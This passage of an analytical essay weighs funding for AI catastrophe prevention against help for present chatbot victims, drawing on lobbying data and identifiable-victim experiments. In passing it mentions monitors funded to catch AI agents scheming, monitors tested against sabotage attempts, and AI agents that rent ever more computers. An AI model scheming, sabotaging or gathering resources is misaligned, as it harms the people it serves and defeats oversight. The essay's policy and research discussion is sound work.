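The philosophical case for putting identifiable victims first fits trapped miners better than it fits the best-known AI cases. Mathias Habib and Sam Nelson are already dead and can't be rescued. Their families may be owed compensation, but safer chatbots would mostly protect statistical victims. If a million users each faced an independent 1 in 100,000 risk of death, about ten would die on average, and the chance of at least one death would be above 99.99%. On the ex ante view, each user has a very weak claim to protection, but on the ex post view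 they have a strong one, since someone will almost certainly die without the safeguard. The better moral case for protecting chatbot users before preventing a rare catastrophe therefore rests on the near-certainty of harm, and would be equally strong if no victim had ever been publicly named.

### Harms that can be measured and answered for

One argument for putting identifiable harms first is that funders can see whether their money is reducing them, and this argument doesn't depend on a theory of claims. Suppose a product contributes to 400 deaths a year and a new safeguard halves that number. Chance alone would typically move the yearly toll by about 20, so a fall to 200 would be clear within a year. If the toll didn't fall, the funder could stop paying for the safeguard and try something else.

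Suppose there is a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe over ten years, and a research programme may have halved it. The chance of a decade without a catastrophe is 99.5% if the programme worked and 99% if it did nothing. A funder who initially thought the programme equally likely to be effective or useless would be only 50.1% confident that it was effective after ten years without a catastrophe. The funder would have learned almost nothing from the outcome, so a useless programme could continue for decades.

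Known harm also makes it easier to hold someone responsible. Jenni and Loewenstein observe that people can clearly assign blame once a victim has been harmed but can hardly do so beforehand. A court can examine what ChatGPT told a particular teenager and what OpenAI did about it. A company that expects to lose such cases has a reason to fix its product, whether or not it cares about the public good. An outsider could also check whether OpenAI had adopted the restrictions the Habibs want.

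Present harms aren't always easy to measure, however. OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death, and no one can tell from one person's conversations what would have happened without them. Many present harms that worry the industry's critics are as diffuse as a future catastrophe. If AI lowers wages or a data centre adds to pollution, most of the people affected are statistical victims, and economists or epidemiologists may argue for years about how much AI contributed.

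Lawsuits also work best for harms that happen repeatedly, because a company can learn from one case before the next. After a large enough catastrophe a company might be unable to pay, and after human extinction nobody would be left to sue it. But regulators can hold companies to account before anyone is hurt, as food inspectors do when they fine a dirty restaurant. An inspector can prove that an AI developer skipped a required test, even if no one can prove that the test would have prevented a disaster. So the evidential argument gives funders a good reason to favour work with checkable results, including some work on catastrophic risk, but much less reason to assume that a harm is small because they can't measure it.

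### Whether talk of catastrophe serves the companies

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Technology executives and many AI scientists signed it. A law professor writing in Flux that year asked why people who were building and profiting from AI would lead such a campaign, and suggested two reasons.

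One is cost. Existing AI systems produced false information, reproduced discriminatory patterns, helped governments and companies watch people, displaced workers and used a lot of energy. Fixing those problems would take staff and money, and the professor noted that investors had recently rewarded technology companies for laying off people who worked on privacy, security and ethics. Acting on extinction risk, by contrast, might require little more than white papers, workshops and donations to sympathetic computer science laboratories.

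The other is publicity, or as the professor put it, "Doomsaying is great marketing". A technology that could end humanity must be very powerful, so businesses will worry about falling behind if they don't buy it, and politicians will worry that regulation might let China get ahead. The professor also pointed out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had both signed the statement and warned that the company would leave Europe if regulation became too burdensome.

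The Flux article argues that money and attention are finite, in answer to the objection that society can deal with both kinds of harm. It adds that the statement's use of the word "priority" implies this limit.

The argument about motives is plausible, but it doesn't settle whether the warning is true, since a company may profit from a true warning as easily as from a false one. The professor believed most of the signatories were sincere, and not all of them worked in the industry. A better test of the argument is how companies respond to proposals that would cost them money. Executives who wanted only the publicity would support voluntary research and oppose binding rules, while those who feared extinction should accept at least some rules that hurt their profits.

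The prediction about what action would look like was partly right. Much preventive work consists of research grants, but $108 million for a single organisation is hard to call a token gesture, and it came from a funder that doesn't sell AI models. Whether such spending takes anything from people already harmed depends on where the money would otherwise have gone. A foundation that funds work on discrimination or workers' rights loses nothing when a donor who would never have supported that work pays for alignment research. Attention may be different, since a legislature has limited time for AI. Surveys and experiments can test whether worry about catastrophe reduces worry about present harms.

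### The view that the risk is overstated

Some critics also think the catastrophic risk itself is small. The Flux article calls it low because the models of 2023 worked by predicting the next word, sound or pixel, and the professor saw no obvious path from there to a system with hostile intentions that could defeat every effort to contain it. In the main alternative scenario, people give AI control over infrastructure, defence and markets, and a series of unlikely events then destroys civilisation. The article treats this as only slightly more plausible.

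This is a judgement about mechanisms in the systems of its time, and it includes no estimate of probability. Developers have since built AI agents, and the Frontier Model Forum is funding monitors to catch these agents scheming. That shows the industry takes the possibility seriously, but it doesn't show that catastrophe is likely. Next-word prediction describes how a model produces its output and leaves open what a system built around the model could do. The scenario in which people hand over control doesn't require hostile intent.

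If the critics are right that the probability is overstated, they don't need the earlier arguments. Suppose the advisers in Curran's example had exaggerated, and Arthur's donation would lower the risk by only 1 in 20 million. The research would then save five lives on average and the treatment ten, so even someone willing to add up tiny claims would treat the patients.

But a "low" risk can mean very different numbers. Jones's benchmark of 1% is low by everyday standards, yet it puts the expected loss to Americans at about $34 trillion. At that level, a $160 million grant would pay for itself if it removed about 1 part in 210,000 of the risk. If the true risk were one in a million, the expected loss would be about $3.4 billion, and the grant would have to remove about 1 part in 21, which few single grants could plausibly do. A critic who put the risk at one in a thousand would need the grant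 to remove only about 1 part in 21,000, and could reasonably support it while still thinking that most people who warn about extinction exaggerate.

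## The case that public support exists but is not acted on

Some campaigners for AI regulation think the public already supports it and that something else is holding it back. In an NBC exit poll at the US midterm elections of November 2026, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good (NDTV Profit, *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, 2026). Five weeks earlier, six technology companies had agreed at the White House to regulate themselves, in a pact that President Trump called "morally binding" (Infobae, *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington*, 2026). The exit poll measures only concern about AI. But if people do want prevention, advocates gain little by persuading more of them, and would do better to find out why legislatures don't pass the rules and why foundations can't turn money into finished work.

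### Why a few companies can outweigh millions of people

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Mancur Olson argued that a small group with a lot to lose will usually organise, while a large group whose members each have a little to gain usually won't. Suppose a law requiring independent safety tests would cost four AI developers $500 million each per year, and would be worth $10 a year to each of 340 million Americans. The law would cost $2 billion a year and be worth $3.4 billion, so the country should pass it. But a developer that spends $5 million on lobbying can expect to save more than that in a year if it lowers the chance of the law passing by more than one percentage point. A citizen with $10 at stake won't spend an afternoon reading the bill. A campaign group could read it for her, but she would benefit from the group's work even if only other people paid for it.

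The political scientist James Q. Wilson later sorted policies by who benefits and who bears the burden. This table uses his labels, and the AI examples are illustrations.

| | A few pay | Many pay |
|---|---|---|
| **A few gain** | Interest-group politics: publishers and AI developers fight over copyright | Client politics: a subsidy for chip makers |
| **Many gain** | Entrepreneurial politics: compulsory safety tests at the developers' expense | Majoritarian politics: safety research paid for out of general taxes |

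Wilson found it surprising that legislatures ever pass laws that burden a few firms for everyone's benefit. He thought they usually do so because a skilled campaigner has used a scandal or crisis to stir up a public that already agreed. His standard example was Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate whose campaign led to the US car safety law of 1966. General Motors unintentionally helped him by hiring private detectives to investigate him, for which its president had to apologise to a Senate committee. The families suing OpenAI could help bring about a chatbot law in a similar way, though it might do nothing about catastrophic risks.

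Olson and Wilson can explain why a country lacks rules that most of its voters favour, but their argument is much weaker as an explanation for a small public research budget. Tax-funded alignment research costs AI companies almost nothing, and some of them want it enough to contribute. OpenAI gave £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, according to UK AISI, the institute that runs it. Universities and laboratories also have a concentrated interest in asking for grants.

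### What AI companies spend on politics

AI companies' spending on lobbying has grown quickly from a low base. Infobae reports that Nvidia, which designs the chips used to train many AI models, spent $640,000 on federal lobbying in 2024 and $6 million in 2025. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million and Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, citing the Financial Times. All three then set quarterly records between July and September, when Nvidia reported $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million.

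Those three figures total $5.79 million. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO), gives about $7.5 million for the same quarter, 61% more than a year earlier. Infobae attributes the gap between the two totals to the companies' different accounting methods. Older technology companies spend more. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) puts Meta's spending for the quarter at $5.9 million.

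By POGO's count, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia have spent about $37 million on federal lobbying since the start of 2024, less than a quarter of what Coefficient Giving awarded to Resolution alone. Greater wealth alone therefore can't explain the companies' advantage in Washington over people who want prevention. Lobbyists follow each bill and know which staff member is drafting it, work that a research grant doesn't fund.

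The filings also list the topics a company lobbied on, but not which side it took. OpenAI lobbied on safety oversight and on antitrust protection for competitors that share information. Sharing information could help them warn each other of dangers. POGO acknowledges that some of the companies favour more oversight, but it quotes Brendan Steinhauser, head of the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, as saying that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

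Election spending in 2026 contradicts him. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that wants light federal regulation, raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). It spent at least $54 million on the midterms. Its rival Public First, which wants stricter rules, says it spent more than $63 million. But Public First's backers include Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, so the group is closer to the rich altruist who pays for a public good because nobody else will than to ordinary beneficiaries organising themselves.

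The two networks fought hardest over the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI law. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, and he lost his primary in June. Because the losing side spent nearly twice as much, his defeat is poor evidence that spending decides elections. It could still have served Leading the Future's purpose if other lawmakers took it as a warning. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, thinks the network meant to scare lawmakers away from AI safety entirely, as the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports.

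If so, the threat soon weakened. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that by late October only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The campaign finance experts Sledge interviewed thought the industry had noticed how unpopular it was. Another reason, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, was that Leading the Future considered money more effective in primaries. If the experts are right, public opinion had begun to restrain the companies even though most of the public never organised.

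### How a popular opinion can decide few votes

A lawmaker who ignores a popular demand loses votes over it only if people choose candidates on that issue. In a hypothetical electorate of 1,000 voters, 700 favour compulsory safety tests and 300 oppose them. If 1% of the supporters and 5% of the opponents choose a candidate on this issue alone, a candidate who backs the tests gains 7 votes and loses 15. The candidate would do better to oppose the tests, even though a poll would correctly show 70% support for them.

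Each voter also casts a single vote on a whole bundle of positions. Someone who wants AI tests may vote for a candidate who opposes them because she agrees with him about taxes. If both candidates say they favour safe AI, even a voter who cares about nothing else can't choose between them. Bills also often fail in committees, which lobbyists follow but most voters don't.

Sources disagree about whether AI has become an issue that moves votes. HR NEWS, a newsletter, wrote just before the midterms that voters were wary of AI but didn't rank it high, while the Daily Caller News Foundation cites exit polling in which 56% called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote. The exit polling combines two very different issues. People who live near a data centre can point to the building and to their electricity bills, so Olson would expect them to organise. *Dems made Big Tech a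 foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio after campaigning on unease about data centres, but his voters may have no opinion about alignment research.

### Whether the field lacks money or people

Donors don't need a majority in Congress, so lobbying can't explain why a promising project goes without a grant. Several funders say the explanation is a shortage of people. Coefficient Giving wrote in September 2026 that staff time was its main constraint, and that there were more promising projects than people to work on them. It launched a public call for founders the same month. Its *Project Tailwind* page calls top talent "the bottleneck to progress" and offers a bounty to anyone who refers a successful founder. The grants start at $200,000 and can exceed $200 million. In 2025, when it was called Open Philanthropy, the funder used *A Call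 for AI Safety Research* to offer about $40 million for technical research, and said it could spend substantially more if the applications were good enough.

Project Tailwind is good evidence that Coefficient Giving can't find enough founders who meet its standards, because a funder that was running out of money would be unlikely to pay people to find more applicants. It is weaker evidence of a shortage across the field, because Coefficient Giving also says it turns down good proposals to concentrate on its most important bets. More money for salaries could also partly relieve the shortage of people. Coefficient Giving encourages grantees to pay more to compete for talent, presumably because some people who won't leave an AI company at today's pay would leave for a higher salary.

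Applicants for small grants have had a different experience. In the summer of 2026 grantmaking.ai, a new platform for funding work on existential risk from AI, offered $1 million in grants of $5,000 to $50,000. It received 581 applications and funded 33, at an average of $30,303, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). (Manifund, a platform for public grant proposals, also houses grantmaking.ai.)

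The success rate of under 6% may reflect how the round was set up rather than a severe shortage of money. The organisers had fixed the sum in advance and made it easy to apply, since individuals needed no organisation behind them and could submit several proposals. The Alignment Project's first round had a similar rate, as did a round for projects in many fields run by the blog Astral Codex Ten (*ACX Grants Results 2025*, 2025).

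| Round | Applications | Shortlisted or endorsed | Funded | Share funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grantmaking.ai, 2026 | 581 | 91 | 33 | 5.7% |
| Alignment Project, first round | more than 800 | 101 | 60 | under 7.5% |
| ACX Grants, 2025 | 654 | not given | 42 | 6.4% |

Rejection rates are a poor measure of the funding shortfall if the Alignment Project, with £27 million, and grantmaking.ai, with $1 million, reject applicants at nearly the same rate. Funders also reject applicants for reasons other than a lack of money. Astral Codex Ten cites lack of money, but also conflicts of interest and ideas that it couldn't evaluate in enough depth.

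Reviewers for grantmaking.ai endorsed 91 projects, and 33 projects won grants. If all the winners were among those endorsed, 58 projects that a reviewer thought worth funding got nothing from the round. Funding them at the average rate would have cost about $1.8 million more. That is a real shortage for the applicants, unless they found the money elsewhere, but a trivial sum for a funder like Coefficient Giving. A commenter on *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* claimed that there was too much funding and not enough great applicants. This surplus could exist alongside the applicants' shortage if the money is held by funders who don't make grants as small as $30,000.

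In *We're building grantmaking.ai*, the platform's founders blame the way money gets from donors to projects. They describe applicants who answer the same questions for five funders, and donors who can't tell whether a project is already funded or needs $30,000 to survive another quarter. They add that large funders often pass over projects that are too small or outside their networks.

Thin staffing probably makes this worse. Manifund estimates that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a pool of several donors' money, will give away $40 million in 2026 with about one full-time employee. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, has publicly named three people on its AI resilience team. But a small team can work quickly if it makes a few large grants, so headcount alone doesn't prove that applications are piling up. It is also unclear how hard funders are trying to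 hire. Coefficient Giving's careers page listed no open roles in mid-October, a month after it described itself as short of staff, but still accepted general expressions of interest.

Late decisions are more direct evidence of a bottleneck. Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that funds academic research, closed two calls for AI safety proposals in May 2026 and promised decisions by the end of the summer. It had announced no awards by 1 November, though it may have told the winners privately. A late award could also mean that a donor is hesitating over the money, but that can't explain the delays at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommended $63 million in its main 2026 round after predicting $14 million to $28 million. The chief executive of the company that runs the round said its process had delayed decisions and left some applications unfunded even though evaluators had recommended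 them.

### The reply that capacity follows predictable funding

People who want more money spent now reply that the shortage of founders and staff is a result of past funding. EA Funds, a charity that runs several grant programmes, argues that established organisations can receive large grants only because someone once gave them small grants to get started.

Suppose an organisation can increase its staff by at most 50% a year and still function. If it has 10 people and steady funding, it can reach about 34 after three years. If the money arrives only at the start of the third year, it will have at most 15 people at the end of that year, however large the grant. Some organisations can grow much faster. BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety, went from 6 staff to 20 in six months, according to its chief executive, but it already had a three-year grant of $25.6 million.

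Unpredictable funding also makes grant-makers refuse projects they think are good. Bergal (2023) reported that applications to the Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to researchers, rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023. Over the same period, the money available to the field fell, and the fund raised its standards so far that it would have rejected 28% of the grants it had made earlier in 2022. Then, because it was unsure of its future income, the fund put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that met the higher standard (Long-Term Future Fund, 2023).

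A researcher whom the fund turned away in 2023 might, with a grant, have been running an organisation by 2026 and been ready for one of Project Tailwind's larger grants. A lack of money can't have been the fund's only problem, since it closed in August 2026 with about $3.7 million unspent. Its managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals and policy work. But if even a modest number of people gave up on the field in 2023 because they couldn't get funding, that contributed to the talent shortage Coefficient Giving now reports.

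## Does naming a victim raise support?

People often explain why preventive work struggles to raise money by citing the identifiable victim effect, the tendency to give more to help a specific person than an anonymous group. If the effect is strong, AI safety organisations are at a disadvantage against causes that can point to a particular victim, and could reduce it by telling stories like Mathias Habib's. Psychologists have tested the effect since the 1990s. Several early experiments found a large difference, but most of the bigger ones that followed did not.

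### Why an identified victim might matter more

Jenni and Loewenstein tested four possible causes of the effect: vividness, certainty, the share of the people at risk who can be saved, and whether people decide to help before or after the accident. In the first study, 86 people rated scenarios without knowing which details mattered, and another 41 compared the scenarios side by side.

The share of the group that was saved made the most difference. Participants read about a road safety programme that would save 25 lives a year. In one version these were all 25 people who die at a particular interchange, and in the other they were 25 of the 50,000 who die on American roads. Of the 86 raters, 44 gave the interchange programme a higher priority, 13 a lower one, and 29 rated the two equally. People who saw both versions together preferred the interchange by 21 to 3, with 17 undecided, so they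 seem to endorse the preference on reflection.

The evidence for the other three causes was weaker. Describing a crash victim as a young secretary on her way to visit her parents made no significant difference. Certain deaths ranked above uncertain ones only when participants couldn't compare the two directly. Asked to choose between preventing someone's exposure to a pesticide and treating them afterwards, 24 raters put prevention first and 12 put treatment first. This is slight evidence against the idea that people dislike prevention as such, although some raters may have reasoned that the authorities could prevent exposure simply by not spraying.

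The second study questioned 121 visitors to Pittsburgh's airport. Some imagined running a hospital and refusing a poisoned child an experimental treatment with a 0.1% chance of success. Others imagined refusing to pay for a screening programme when there was a 0.1% chance that any local child would be exposed to a fatal dose. In both cases a child then died. People felt about 0.8 points more responsible, on a seven-point scale, for the child they had refused to treat. This shows an identifiable victim effect on guilt, but guilt may not lead people to donate.

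The share of people saved mattered again, though less clearly. A pedestrian overpass that would save two lives a year scored about 0.9 points higher out of ten when the two were among four deaths at one intersection than when they were among 1,700 in Pennsylvania, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Jenni and Loewenstein suggested that the share saved might account for the whole identifiable victim effect, but acknowledged that a programme saving 25 out of 25 people may simply sound more effective than one saving 25 out of 50,000.

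Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, later measured how much people gave to victims when they had no personal details about them. In their laboratory game, some participants kept their money while others lost it, and those who kept theirs could give to someone who had lost it, known to them only by a number. They gave more when the recipient had already been drawn than when the draw was about to happen. An appeal for Habitat for Humanity, a housing charity, also raised more when it said that a family "has been selected" rather than "will be selected", though neither version identified the family. This suggests that people give more when they know a particular victim already exists, even if they don't know who it is, and a campaign to prevent a future AI disaster can't point to such a victim.

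### One child or eight

Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, asked 247 students at the Hebrew University to imagine that either one sick child or eight needed a drug, and to say how much they would contribute. The drug cost a total of 1.5 million shekels, about $300,000, in both cases. It would go to all the children or none, which kept the share saved constant.

| What students learned | Average offer for one child | Average offer for eight children |
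|---|---|---|
| No details | 47 | 44 |
| Age | 26 | 47 |
| Age and name | 73 | 45 |
| Age, name and photograph | 84 | 43 |

Giving full details raised the average offer for one child by 78% but didn't raise offers for the group of eight. Kogut and Ritov concluded that the effect is mostly limited to single victims. A name without a photograph made no significant difference. Across all versions, students offered about as much to save one child as to save eight, an example of scope insensitivity.

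These figures are noisy because the groups averaged only about 30 students each. For instance, the offer was 26 when students learned a child's age and 47 when they didn't, a difference that is probably due to chance. But Kogut and Ritov found the same advantage for a single identified child in a second experiment and in a third that used real contributions.

The advantage also depends on whether people compare causes. In *The singularity effect of identified victims in separate and joint evaluations* (2005), Kogut and Ritov found that one identified child attracted more support than a group when people judged the appeals separately, but people choosing between them preferred the group. A foundation comparing proposals is closer to making that choice than someone reading a news story about a lawsuit, who is closer to judging a single appeal. So if the effect is real, it should distort public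 donations more than large grants.

### A real appeal for money

In the best-known experiment, from *Sympathy and callousness* (2006), Small, Loewenstein and Slovic paid 121 people at a university in Pennsylvania $5 each in cash for completing an unrelated survey, then gave them a letter asking for donations to Save the Children. One version contained statistics about hunger in Africa, and the other had a photograph and short description of a little girl. People gave an average of $1.17 after reading the statistics and $2.83 after reading about the girl.

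Half of the participants had first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics. The lesson narrowed the gap mainly by reducing gifts to the girl, which fell to an average of $1.36. The average gift in response to the statistics barely changed, at $1.26.

The evidence was mixed for the usual explanation, that the girl arouses more sympathy. People who read about her did not report significantly stronger feelings than people who read the statistics, but feelings and donations were more strongly correlated among those who read about her without the lesson than in the other groups.

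Small and colleagues ran three more experiments and concluded that prompting people to think analytically reduces giving to an identifiable victim without increasing giving to statistical ones. One prompt was to print the statistics beside the appeal for the girl. If so, an AI campaigner who follows the story of a teenager's death with estimates of extinction risk might lose donors moved by the story without gaining any from the estimates.

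### How much of the effect survives

Researchers often express effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely answers spread around the average. Donations in the Save the Children experiment had a standard deviation of around $2, so the gap of $1.66 was roughly 0.9 standard deviations, a very large effect for a one-page letter. But an experiment with about 30 people per group will usually detect only gaps of about 0.7 standard deviations or more. Small studies that find a statistically significant effect therefore tend to overstate its size, and journals have often been less likely to publish studies that don't find one.

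In 2016 Lee and Feeley pooled 41 effects from 22 experiments and found a correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping, equivalent to about 0.10 standard deviations. Raiyan (2026), in *Narrative over Numbers*, reports the 0.10 as Lee and Feeley's estimate for a single identified victim, and an effect near zero for identified groups. In the Save the Children experiment, 0.10 standard deviations would be about 20 cents.

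Even this may be too high, because the three largest experiments in the pool found almost no effect, including one with 12,802 participants and a correlation of 0.004. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, reanalysed the pooled results and allowed for the possibility that unsuccessful experiments had gone unpublished. They estimated the correlation at 0.002, and the data favoured no effect over some effect by about 15 to 1.

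Maier and colleagues also repeated the Save the Children experiment, with hypothetical donations. In the original, the type of victim accounted for about 6% of the variation in donations. *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, lists the new attempt as failed, with an estimate of zero and an upper limit of 0.3%. That rules out anything close to the original result, but not the much smaller average effect that Lee and Feeley found, since an effect of 0.10 standard deviations would account for only about 0.25% of the variation.

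People might also behave differently when the money is real. If a pledge is hypothetical, they could be generous to everyone, which would hide a preference for the girl. That can't be the whole explanation, because Kogut and Ritov found their effect with hypothetical money too. A later team repeated their second experiment in 2019, asking 1,835 Americans how much of an imaginary $5 they would give. A name and photograph made no detectable difference, whether the money was for one child or eight. The average offer was around $3 and many people chose the maximum, so the $5 limit may have hidden a small effect. The experiment was still sensitive enough to show that people offered 0.24 standard deviations less to Russian children than to American ones.

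*The elusive power of the individual victim* also found no advantage for appeals about one person over appeals about many. Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll (2024), in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, ran five experiments with 7,996 people in total. In one, people imagined buying Christmas presents for 20 children from poor families. They offered an average of $64 if they saw a photograph of one of the children and $73 if they didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Adding a story about a four-year-old called Laura stirred more emotion but didn't increase the offers. In another, a letter from parents to a child who had died of cancer stirred more emotion than a description of a hospital's work, but attracted less money.

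Identifying a single victim probably raises giving by at most about a tenth of a standard deviation, and perhaps not at all. This estimate is uncertain mainly because the newer experiments used hypothetical money and the experiments with cash were small. An effect of that size can't explain a large shortfall in funding for preventive work. Free-riding, or doubt that the work will succeed, could have a much greater effect.

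Jessica McClure's family received over $700,000, but people remember her case because it was exceptional, and many identified victims receive nothing from strangers. Her rescue also reached an enormous audience. If 35 million people had followed it (an invented figure) and one in 500 had sent $10, they would have given $700,000. An appeal for preventive health care might have raised as much per viewer, but few television stations would have broadcast it for 58 hours. News coverage may explain the advantage of named victims better than the generosity of each person who hears about them. These experiments can't test that, because the researchers give every participant an appeal to read.

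AI models may show the effect more strongly than people do, which would matter if funders used them to screen applications. In 51,955 trials, Raiyan asked 16 language models to allocate up to $5 from an imaginary charity budget. On average, the models gave identified victims 0.22 standard deviations more than statistical victims. Results varied widely between models, and some models specialised for reasoning favoured the statistical victims.

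### An experiment with stories about AI

Tabi Ward led the most direct test of the effect for AI risks as her honours thesis. Her team used ChatGPT to draft short stories about risks including biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons, then edited them for consistency. For each risk, one version of the story was about a single victim and another used statistics to describe the scale of the problem. The team recruited 1,794 members of the public in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Each person read one story and rated their concern about AI risks before and after.

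Both kinds of story increased concern, but stories about a single victim increased it by 0.06 points more on the rating scale (standard error 0.03, p = 0.016). This difference is statistically significant but very small, equivalent to six in every hundred readers choosing a rating one point higher.

The team then used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the difference could be explained by readers' ratings of how vivid the story was and how controllable the risk seemed.

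−0.06 (total) ≈ −0.04 (through vividness) + 0.002 (through control) − 0.02 (remainder)

The total is negative because the team coded single-victim stories as 1 and statistical stories as 2, and readers of the statistical stories were less concerned. The team concluded that single-victim stories raised more concern because readers found them more vivid.

A caption on one of the study's charts contradicts this, with the single-victim stories described as less vivid to readers. The effect through vividness is the change in vividness when a statistical story replaces a single-victim one, multiplied by the change in concern for each extra point of vividness. That product is −0.04, so if more vivid stories increase concern, readers must have found the statistical stories less vivid, as the team wrote in the text.

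The caption could be right only if vivid stories reduced concern, which is unlikely, or if the team had swapped the labels of the two versions in its analysis. A swap would also reverse the main finding, meaning that the statistical stories had caused more concern. A mistake in the caption is more likely, because it uses the codes 0 and 1 where the analysis uses 1 and 2, while the text describes the direction consistently. The data and code are public, so anyone could settle the question by comparing the average vividness ratings of the two versions.

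Even if the text is right, the team's claim that vividness explains the whole effect is too strong. The remaining effect of −0.02 has a standard error of 0.03, so it could plausibly be zero or as large as the total effect. The team also varied the type of victim, not vividness alone, so readers who were more worried for some other reason may have rated their story as more vivid. Jenni and Loewenstein did vary the amount of personal detail and found no consistent benefit.

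The most compelling story described a victim of a nerve agent that an AI system had designed. It was set in the future, while the other stories came from news reports. This suggests that an invented victim can hold readers' attention, which is mildly encouraging for people who campaign about disasters that haven't happened. But nerve agents are frightening whether or not AI is involved, and with only one such story, we can't tell whether readers responded to the subject or the fictional setting.

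The experiment's most important limitation is that it measured concern without requiring participants to give anything up. Moche and colleagues found that a more personal appeal can increase emotion without increasing donations, so a 0.06-point rise in concern is very weak evidence that a story would raise money for research.

### Whether campaigners should tell vivid stories

Ward's team advises people who want to increase concern about AI to use vivid stories, ideally with a human victim. They contrast two ways of explaining the danger. One is a puzzle about an AI system told to make an exact copy of a strawberry, which many readers would struggle to see as dangerous. The other describes AI systems that do human work, earn money and rent more computers until there are billions of them. The second is easier to picture, but it contains no victim, so the experiment provides little support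 for preferring it.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that mobilising people around everyday AI harms can create demand for structural measures. Policymakers respond more to issues that the public ranks as important, so the strategy depends on making AI a higher priority for people as well as raising their concern about it. Ward's experiment didn't ask readers to rank AI against other problems. The demand must also carry over from one harm to another, and voters angry about a chatbot might be satisfied with age checks. Political scientists at the University of Zurich studied more than 10,000 people to test the opposite worry, that doomsday headlines distract people from present harms.

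Vivid stories can mislead, as Ward's team acknowledges. It suggests that the television series *Chernobyl* may have gone too far in the case of nuclear power. Critics of the way people remember nuclear accidents similarly argue that a few dramatic events can weigh more in people's minds than the steady toll from burning coal, whose victims nobody can name. Kogut and Ritov cite an experiment by Stapel and Velthuijsen in which people read either a vivid or a dull newspaper report of a car accident. Both reports gave the same information, but readers of the vivid one thought themselves more likely to have an accident, so at least one group must have misjudged the odds.

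Retelling can make the distortion worse. In an experiment on how people pass on information about risks, messages became more negative the more they were retold, especially on a topic people dreaded. Showing people the original information again did not correct the bias.

A story can also direct money to the wrong work. Suppose $1 million would save one life on average if spent on protection against chemical attacks, and ten if spent on monitoring AI agents. A nerve agent story that moved $10 million from monitoring to chemical protection would result in 90 more deaths on balance, even if it made everyone more concerned about AI and so counted as a success in Ward's experiment.

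Campaigners could reduce this problem by stating how likely the event is. Small and colleagues' results suggest that numbers might weaken the story's appeal, but if naming a victim adds at most 20 cents to a donation, campaigners would lose little by including the numbers.

The other objection is that frightened people may not support research. They might instead stop using chatbots, demand a ban or decide that nothing can be done. In Ward's data, the indirect effect through perceived control was close to zero, so the single-victim stories apparently did not raise support by making AI risks seem more manageable.

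Some evidence suggests, by contrast, that concern and support can rise together. *Effective AI Outreach*, a forum post, describes a survey in which respondents spent three minutes on educational material about AI. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 80% said they were more supportive of federal AI regulation. But respondents judged their own change in views, and people who have just read a persuasive argument may overstate its effect. A person can also favour strict rules without wanting to pay for alignment research.

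### Telling people what share of a danger they can remove

Jenni and Loewenstein's results suggest that people would respond better to a project that removes most of a small danger than to one that removes a tiny part of a large danger. Emphasizing the share of a danger that a project removes has an advantage over storytelling, because it gives donors some information about what their money would do. People who saw both options side by side also favored the project that removes the larger share. The evidence is thin, since it comes from two small studies that measured priorities and not donations.

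The advice would be hard to apply to the largest AI risks. On Jones's figures, Resolution's grant could pay for itself by removing less than 0.0005% of the danger, which would impress few donors, and no one knows the true figure. A developer of monitoring tools could more honestly report that a monitor had caught, say, 80 of 100 sabotage attempts in a test, as long as donors understood that this didn't mean it removed 80% of the risk.

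Promoters of almost any project can claim that it removes a large share of a danger if they define the danger narrowly enough. For example, a safeguard might remove every known case of one type of failure without changing the chance of a catastrophe. Jenni and Loewenstein warn that if policy gives extra weight to named victims, advocates have a similar incentive to emphasise whichever victims help their case.

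Asking people about one recipient before asking about a group has stronger experimental support than naming a victim, but would be difficult to adapt to diffuse AI risks. Moche and colleagues asked some participants how much they would give to one child before asking how much they would give to all 20. These participants offered the group an average of $90, while people asked only about the group offered $47. These donations were hypothetical too, and research that slightly reduces everyone's risk has no single recipient to ask about first.

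### What a test with real donations would look like

A better experiment would give each participant $5 in cash to keep, donate to research on preventing AI disasters, or donate to a fund for families harmed by AI products. The families' fund matters because the older experiments asked people to help the victim they had just read about, or others like her, whereas a donation prompted by Mathias Habib's story would have to benefit somebody else. If the story increased gifts only to the families' fund, it would have raised sympathy but not support for prevention.

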